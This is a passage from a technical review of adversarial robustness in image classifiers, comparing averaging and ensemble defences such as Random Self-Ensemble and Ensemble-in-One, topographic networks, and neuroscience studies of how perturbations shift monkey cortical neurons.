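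Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected the attack, and the figures above come from the corrected version. They now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to measure how far each one is from the original. This check takes a few lines of code and would catch the same error in any attack, because it doesn't rely on the attack's own bookkeeping.

The correction raised the result from about zero to between 11% and 14%. The conclusion still held, but nobody could have known that in advance. A surprisingly low robust accuracy is a reason to check the perturbation budget, just as researchers usually treat a surprisingly high one as a reason to check the gradients.

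Fort argues that the defence still has meaningful robustness. He ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version, with heads on all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. More heads may help somewhat, but this accuracy is less than half of what the original paper claimed for CIFAR-100, and others haven't tried to improve the attack.

His other argument is that some successful attacks change what the picture looks like. At a lecture, he showed the audience attacked images of a house and a sea, which the network classified as a road and a mountain, along with a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the network's labels. Two images and a short list are thin evidence, but the effect is real. In the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fitted their labels. This can't explain an accuracy of 11%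 on CIFAR-10, because adversarially trained networks are still about 75% accurate against perturbations of the same size.

### A thesis on the same design

In a TU Wien thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) reproduced the design and asked whether it could provide "zero-cost robustness", meaning robustness without adversarial training. Jabary trained versions with every combination of three additions: random noise and jitter, shuffling of the resolutions, and a few epochs of single-step adversarial training. Shuffling alone made the network less robust, and all three together worked best.

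When PGD targeted the last layer or the intermediate ones, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell close to zero without the additions but only slightly with them. Since one of the additions is adversarial training, the thesis concludes that the architecture isn't enough by itself.

The thesis also reports that attacks on the ensemble's combined output were mostly ineffective, and counts this in the design's favour. After the work of Zhang and colleagues, it looks more like a sign that the attacks were weak, because the combined output is what the attacker wants to change, and attacking it should work at least as well as attacking a single layer. The good results with all three additions need the same caution, because Jabary didn't generate perturbations against a version that uses a mean. Memory limits also restricted the main evaluation to CIFAR-10.

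### Random Self-Ensemble

Random Self-Ensemble is an older design that is closer to KAP. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise before every convolution, both in training and at test time. To classify an image, it runs the same network several times with different noise, treats each run as a member of the ensemble, and adds up the class probabilities. A KAP block also gets noise before its convolution during training, but KAP then switches the noise off and averages over kernels instead.

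Liu and colleagues tested it with the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, which has no fixed budget. It looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,g(x')$$

where $g$ gets smaller as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. A small $c$ makes the attack reluctant to change the image much. They adapted the attack to the noise, and got these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| $c$ | No defence | Random Self-Ensemble |
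|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 34.8% |

The 86% in the paper's abstract means that few images have an adversarial example close enough for an attack that strongly favours small perturbations to accept. It doesn't measure how many have one within a given distance, so it can't be compared with robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Doubling $c$ from 0.1 to 0.2, the largest value in the table, halves the accuracy.

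Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of averaging by comparing the average of 50 noisy runs with a single run of the same trained network. Averaging added about 8 points of accuracy for $c$ below 0.4 but lowered accuracy for $c$ above 1, where the average change to the image was 0.93 or more. Once the attacker has fooled the network for most noise draws, an average is reliably wrong, whereas a single run is sometimes right by luck. The network did worse against weak attacks when it was trained with noise but tested without it, as in KAP.

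Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They expand the expected loss for small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_n)\right]\approx \ell(f_0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla^2\ell\right)$$

They conclude from this that training with noise limits how steeply the loss can rise. But the extra term measures curvature, and a loss that rises in a straight line has no curvature, however steep it is. Noise penalises steepness only where steepness and curvature occur together, as in the squared-error example earlier.

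Even in the Random Self-Ensemble paper's own tests, adversarial training with PGD was slightly more robust than Random Self-Ensemble, though it took about ten times as long to train. Random Self-Ensemble may be more useful as a certified classifier. It already adds Gaussian noise to the image at test time, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, so the proof for randomized smoothing would apply if a vote replaced the sum of probabilities. A certified radius of 0.5 would then require the winning class to get 99.4% of the votes, so the certified accuracy might be low, but no later attack could reduce it.

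### Ensemble-in-One

In *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021) use different paths through one network as the ensemble's members. They give every convolutional layer of a ResNet-20 a second copy with its own weights. Choosing one copy in each of the 21 layers gives $2^{21}$ paths, or about two million. For each batch, they pick three random paths and train each to classify images that mislead the others, as DVERGE does with separate networks. They then keep a single path, train it a little more and discard the rest.

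The result costs no more to run than an ordinary ResNet-20. Like a KAP network after merging, it is a plain network at test time, so any benefit has to be in the weights. Cai and colleagues tested it on perturbations made for other networks and with PGD on the network itself:

| Network | Transferred, budget 0.03 | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-20 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
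| One member of a DVERGE ensemble of eight | 57.4% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| One path from Ensemble-in-One | 64.1% | 52.4% | 3.4% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, accuracy is 64.1% if the attacker has to use other networks and 3.4% if the attacker has the weights. The training made the network different from the ones the attacker was using, but the network still has many adversarial examples of its own.

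The rise in accuracy from 0.1% to 52.4% at 0.01 is probably mostly real, because a plain network with no randomness and no unusual way of combining scores has few sources of gradient masking. However, the only attack that used the network's weights was PGD with 50 steps. Cai and colleagues also conclude that one path beats ensembles of eight networks. That looks doubtful, since the DVERGE ensemble of eight kept 55.6% accuracy at 0.01 under MORA, a stronger attack, though the two tests may not have used the same trained networks.

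The paths shared many weaknesses. Two random paths have the same weights in half of their layers on average, and perturbations transferred between them much more often than between DVERGE's separate networks. Combining several paths therefore helped less than combining separate networks did. Using three copies of each layer instead of two did not improve the results. When Cai and colleagues added adversarial training to both methods, Ensemble-in-One was no better than DVERGE.

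### Averaging over positions

KAP averages different kernels at one position in the image, whereas feature denoising averages one channel over different positions. Xie and colleagues, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), noticed that adversarial perturbations make a network's channels look noisy, and inserted blocks that smooth them. They were surprised to find that even the simplest version, a mean filter (average pooling with a stride of 1), improved robustness.

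According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the version that worked best replaces each value with a weighted mean over all positions in the channel. Combined with adversarial training, it won a 2018 competition on attacks and defences with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attacks. Contest entries test a defence broadly, but they may not include an attack designed for this particular network.

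The mean filter is the more relevant result for KAP because it suggests that a plain average can add to the benefit of adversarial training. Averaging over positions, like averaging over kernels, shrinks unrelated changes but not a shift that the attacker makes in the same direction at every position. Adversarial training can then counter the perturbations that get through the filter, whereas KAP's training includes nothing that does this.

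Averaging can also take place inside a single kernel. Kernel smoothing, which Wang and colleagues studied in 2020, makes a kernel's neighbouring weights more alike. For example, a row of weights (−1, 2, −1) responds to fine detail, and under an L-infinity budget its output can shift by up to 4 per unit of budget. Smoothing it with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives (−0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, −0.25), which reduces the largest shift to 1. But the same smoothing turns (1, 1, 1), which responds to overall brightness, into (0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25), and the largest shift stays at 3.

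Except at the image borders, smoothing a kernel is the same as blurring the image before applying the original kernel. Smoothing removes fine perturbations, so an attacker who knows about it will use coarse ones. A noise filter presented at AAAI 2025 places its defence in the first layer, using large kernels and max pooling. It has the same weakness, because the later layers have no defence against perturbations that get through the first.

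### Which designs kept their robustness

The percentages below come from different attacks, so the comparison that matters is within each row.

| Design | What it combines | Reported robustness | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, released code | Heads on many layers | 62% under AutoAttack | 11% under an adaptive attack |
| Random Self-Ensemble | Runs with different noise | 86% under C&W with $c=0.03$ | 35% with $c=0.2$ |
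| Ensemble-in-One | Paths, during training only | 64% on transferred attacks | 3% under PGD |
| Feature denoising with adversarial training | Positions in a channel | Better than adversarial training alone | 50.6% against 48 contest attacks |

Ensemble Everything Everywhere lost most of its robustness under attack because much of that robustness depended on steps between the network's weights and its final answer. An attacker can replace such steps with something easier to differentiate, or average them out, and then test the resulting perturbations on the real network. When the robustness comes from the weights themselves, the attacker has no such steps to replace. Ensemble-in-One made the weights somewhat more robust, which is why it did well at a perturbation budget of 0.01, but the improvement was too small to withstand attacks at three times that budget.

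The defences that held up best involved adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues write that all other empirical defences of this kind have been broken. This is probably because adversarial training repeatedly searches for the network's current weaknesses and corrects them, while the other methods rely on a guess about what those weaknesses will be. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, though, because training against a weak attack can teach a network to defeat only that attack. This is another reason to run a stronger test on Jabary's best version, which used single-step attacks in training.

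Unlike Ensemble Everything Everywhere, KAP has no combining rule or test-time noise that an attacker could remove, which is an advantage. Otherwise it is most like Ensemble-in-One, since both are plain networks trained without attacks on their own current weights. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with transferred perturbations, which is another reason to test KAP against perturbations made on the noise-only network.

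## Evidence from topographic networks and from neurons

If redundancy makes a network harder to fool, it should help even without an averaging layer. Some topographic networks provide a test, because their training makes neighbouring units similar while the next layer still receives each unit's output separately.

### Two penalties on differences between neighbours

Truong and Hasson (2026), in *Beyond topography*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They arranged the 121 units of the last hidden layer on an 11 by 11 sheet and added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

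$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spatial}}$$

The weight-similarity penalty is the average distance $\|w_u-w_v\|$ between the incoming weights of adjacent units. The activation-similarity penalty is the average of $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between adjacent units' activations over a batch of images. They trained ten networks for each penalty at each of six values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 3, and ten without a penalty.

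The networks without a penalty were usually the most accurate. Strong penalties lowered accuracy by up to 2%, and penalties for weight similarity lowered it more than those for activation similarity. On MNIST, the weakest penalties raised accuracy slightly.

### Noisy weights and noisy images

Truong and Hasson then added random noise to the weights that connect the sheet to the class scores. On MNIST, accuracy fell by up to 5% with weight similarity and by up to 20% with activation similarity. On both datasets, the weight-similarity networks also withstood this noise better than the networks without a penalty.

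Redundancy should help here because the noise on each connection is independent and so partly cancels across similar units, whereas a change to the image shifts all those units the same way.

There may also be a simpler cause, the scale of the weights. The units use ReLU, so halving a unit's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doing this for every unit also halves the weight-similarity penalty. Training can therefore lower the penalty partly by shrinking incoming weights and enlarging outgoing ones, and noise of a fixed size has less relative effect on large weights. The activation-similarity penalty doesn't depend on scale, which fits its weaker results. Scaling the noise to the size of the weights could separate the two explanations.

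Truong and Hasson corrupted images with white noise, pink noise (which has more coarse structure) and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white). The activation-similarity networks tended to lose the least accuracy under these types of noise.

None of these tests on small networks involved an attacker, so they are weak evidence of resistance to adversarial perturbations, which shift units much further than random noise of the same length.

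### A larger network under a single-step attack

Truong and Hasson also added a 16 by 16 sheet before the class scores of a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet, then trained the network further on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Accuracy averaged about 89% over five networks per setting, with or without a penalty. The penalties also made little difference under noise. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost at the strongest level of each corruption.

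| Corruption | No penalty | Weight similarity, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 26.1 | 25.4 |
| Pink noise | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Blanked-out centre | 47.4 | 49.1 |

They attacked these networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the forerunner of PGD that uses the whole budget $\epsilon$ in a single step. They tested six values of $\epsilon$ from 1/255 to 16/255 on 100 images, the most typical one from each class.

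The table shows the share of images that FGSM never fooled and the effective dimensionality of the sheet's activations. Effective dimensionality is $(\sum_i e_i)^2/\sum_i e_i^2$, where $e_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It is 10 when the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and about 1 when a single direction dominates. The last column gives the effective dimensionality after rescaling each image's activations to the same length.

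| Penalty | Never fooled | Effective dimensionality | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Activation similarity, $\lambda=0.3$ | 29% | 1.0 | 49.2 |
| Activation similarity, $\lambda=1$ | 36% | 1.0 | 44.3 |
| Weight similarity, $\lambda=0.3$ | 40% | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Weight similarity, $\lambda=1$ | 50% | 21.2 | 21.2 |

On this measure, the strongest weight-similarity penalty doubles robustness without reducing accuracy. But the attack is weak. The network without a penalty has no defence and still scores 25%, whereas undefended networks usually keep almost no accuracy under good attacks at half this budget. FGSM must have missed adversarial examples for many of the 100 images, and it may simply have missed more of them in the penalised networks.

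The perturbation sizes support the same conclusion. When FGSM did fool a network, it typically needed a perturbation of only about 1/255, the smallest tested, and this hardly differed between settings. A penalty that made the network generally more stable should have raised that figure. Truong and Hasson suggest instead that the penalties moved more images to stable positions, far from any decision boundary. Running PGD and the Square attack on the same 100 images would show whether they are right.

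A second test used fooling images, which are synthetic patterns optimised until a network confidently assigns them to a chosen class. The attack succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts without a penalty, and in 144 and 146 with the two strengths of the weight-similarity penalty. This difference is too small to support a claim of robustness.

### Units can be correlated without being redundant

Under activation similarity, nearly all the units on the sheet were correlated above 0.96 with one another, and the effective dimensionality fell to about 1. The 256 units appear to have become copies of one unit, yet the network still distinguished 100 classes.

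Truong and Hasson found the reason by rescaling. Each image set an overall level of activity that almost every unit followed, and this common level was enough to satisfy the penalty. The information about the class was in the much smaller differences between units. In a pilot test, removing the common level before classification reduced accuracy by only about 2%. Averaging neighbouring units in such a network would keep the common level and remove much of the information about the class. A high correlation between units therefore doesn't prove that they detect the same feature, and researchers looking for natural kernel groups in a trained network would also need to compare weights.

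The weight similarity penalty really compressed the activations, since rescaling did not change their effective dimensionality. It was also the only penalty that placed correlated units close together on the sheet.

In the table, the share of images never fooled rises steadily as the rescaled dimensionality falls. Compression might therefore explain the FGSM results better than similarity between neighbours does. An ordinary network with a narrower last layer would test this, but Truong and Hasson used the same 256 units throughout. The relationship is less clear in their small networks. Dimensionality fell as the penalty grew on MNIST, but overall dimensionality did not consistently fall on CIFAR-10. Some networks there had both higher dimensionality and more robustness to noise than those without a penalty.

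### Attacks on other topographic networks

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, apply a similar idea to many layers at once. They arrange a layer's kernels on a sheet, blur the sheet by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, and reward the weights for pointing in the same direction as their blurred copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{topo}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C_i'}{\|C_i\|\,\|C_i'\|}$$

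Here $C_i$ is the map formed by the $i$-th incoming weight of every kernel on the sheet, and $C_i'$ is the blurred map. Like KAP, this loss discourages patterns that change quickly from one kernel to the next, but no layer averages anything when the network runs. The formula divides by the size of the weights, so just shrinking them doesn't lower the loss.

Deb and colleagues found that smoother maps went with lower effective dimensionality in both image and language models, whereas accuracy was not significantly related to dimensionality. Accuracy on ImageNet depended on the strength of the reward. At the strongest setting, a ResNet-18 lost 25% relative to the ordinary network. In a comparison with an older topographic method that used eight layers of the network, their method lost 3% and the older one lost 6%.

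TopoNets were designed for accuracy, efficiency and resemblance to the brain, and Dehghani and Bashivan (2023), in *Credit-based self-organization yields cortex-like topography in deep convolutional networks*, also tried to reproduce the layout of the cortex. Neither was designed as a defence. TopoNets would still be useful to test against attacks, because they have smooth maps in all their main convolutional layers but no averaging step. If they resisted PGD and Square better than ordinary networks of equal accuracy, redundancy would be the likely cause.

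Truong and Hasson cite three earlier reports that topographic networks resist adversarial attacks. One studies a spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses. The other two, the KAP paper and the work of Qian and colleagues, use networks that pool neighbouring units, so neither shows the effect of similarity alone. Both have now appeared in journals, KAP in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2025 and Qian and colleagues' paper in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The 2024 bibliography lists KAP only as a preprint because it predates the journal version.

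### What averaging does for a population of neurons

The brain also has ordered maps, and neuroscientists have long asked how much it gains by pooling neighbouring neurons. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, and pooling can cancel only the variation that neurons don't share.

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (1994), recorded pairs of neurons in monkey visual cortex and found an average correlation of 0.12. By the formula for correlated errors, even this weak correlation limits the mean of any number of neurons to the precision of about eight independent ones. Correlations in some cortical circuits exceed 0.4, which would lower the limit to two or three.

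This limit applies to a plain average of neurons that respond alike. Abbott and Dayan, in *The effect of correlated variability on the accuracy of a population code* (1999), showed that correlation doesn't generally limit what a population can encode. Suppose half of the neurons respond more strongly when a line tilts to the right and half respond more weakly, and all of them share some random variation. Subtracting the second half's mean from the first half's cancels the shared variation but keeps the signal. With $K$ neurons and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the variance of half that difference is

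$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{K}$$

For 100 neurons with a correlation of 0.12, the typical error is 0.09σ. A plain mean of 100 neurons that all prefer the same tilt has the same signal but an error of 0.36σ.

KAP can only take the plain mean within a kernel group, although later layers can subtract one group from another. But even the way of combining neurons that works best against random variation may not help against an attacker, who can raise the responses of the first half of the neurons and lower those of the second half.

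### How far a small perturbation moves a neuron

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. For each site $i$, they looked for the perturbation that changed its response $r_i$ the most:

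$$s_i(x,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\epsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|$$

They averaged this over many images and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. The result can be compared with the same measure for a hidden unit, even though the site's responses are in spikes per second and the unit's are in arbitrary units.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a neuron's response, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of the neurons. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the sites' responses. Each day they ran PGD on the model, showed the monkey the original and perturbed images for a tenth of a second each, and retrained the model on the recorded responses. Between the second and sixth days, the shift in response they achieved with an L2 budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold. It was also much larger than the shift from Gaussian noise, so tests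 with random perturbations can badly underestimate a neuron's sensitivity.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks. Better attacks on the neurons could only widen the gap with the adversarially trained units, because the sensitivity measured at the sites is a lower limit on what the best perturbation could do. For the artificial units, Guo and colleagues had exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attacks, so those figures should be close to the true maximum.

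The perturbations were tiny. A budget of 1 is less than the 1.73 needed to turn a single pixel from black to white, and people who saw an image with and without such a perturbation told the two apart 51% of the time, when chance is 50%. With a budget of about 4 on average, Guo and colleagues could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. With a budget of 10, such pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories.

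These measurements bear directly on local averaging because Guo and colleagues describe the responses as multi-unit, meaning that each electrode records several nearby neurons together. Nearby neurons in this area tend to have similar preferences, so a site is already something like a kernel group, a sum over similar neighbours. A barely visible perturbation can still change the response at a site. The individual neurons may be even more sensitive, but summing them has not made the response stable.

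### Fragile neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues see a paradox here, since people and monkeys seem to recognise objects reliably although their neurons are easy to disturb. One of their two explanations is that perception isn't as robust as it seems. Earlier attempts to fool people or monkeys used L2 budgets above 20, which are large enough for an experimenter to paste in another object. Nobody had attacked behaviour with small perturbations and a model that improves from day to day, as Guo and colleagues did with neurons.

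The other explanation is an unknown form of error correction, either across the population or in a later brain area. Averaging is a candidate, but the experiment doesn't test it because Guo and colleagues made each perturbation for one site. As with kernels, a perturbation aimed at one member of a group can shift the group's mean much less than one aimed at the mean. Even if the mean stayed stable under single-site attacks, that would not show that averaging protects it.

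A later area could also be stable because it ignores some changes in its input. If it responds to the summed activity of two neurons, a perturbation that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount has no effect on it, however large the two changes are. This protection depends on the weights, and an attacker who knows them can choose a perturbation that raises the activity of both neurons.

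Random variation in neurons' responses may also protect against adversarial perturbations. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding variation like that of biological neurons makes artificial vision and hearing networks less vulnerable. In these networks, the responses to an original and a perturbed input overlap, so a small shift is hard to tell from ordinary variation. The overlap also creates a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs.

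This mechanism works against averaging. If a perturbation shifts a neuron's response by half its normal standard deviation, the original and perturbed responses overlap by 80%. Averaging 16 neurons that all shift by the same amount but vary independently preserves the shift and divides the standard deviation by four, which reduces the overlap to 32%. A later area that averages away more of the noise therefore receives the perturbation more clearly.

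Guo and colleagues' method could separate some of these explanations. Their model predicts the responses of all 21 sites at once, so the same procedure could search for the perturbation that most changes the mean response of several similar sites, or the output of a decoder trained to identify the object. If averaging were enough, the mean would change much less than a single site's response, relative to how much each normally varies between pictures. If only the decoder's output stayed stable, the protection would have to come from how the decoder weights the sites.
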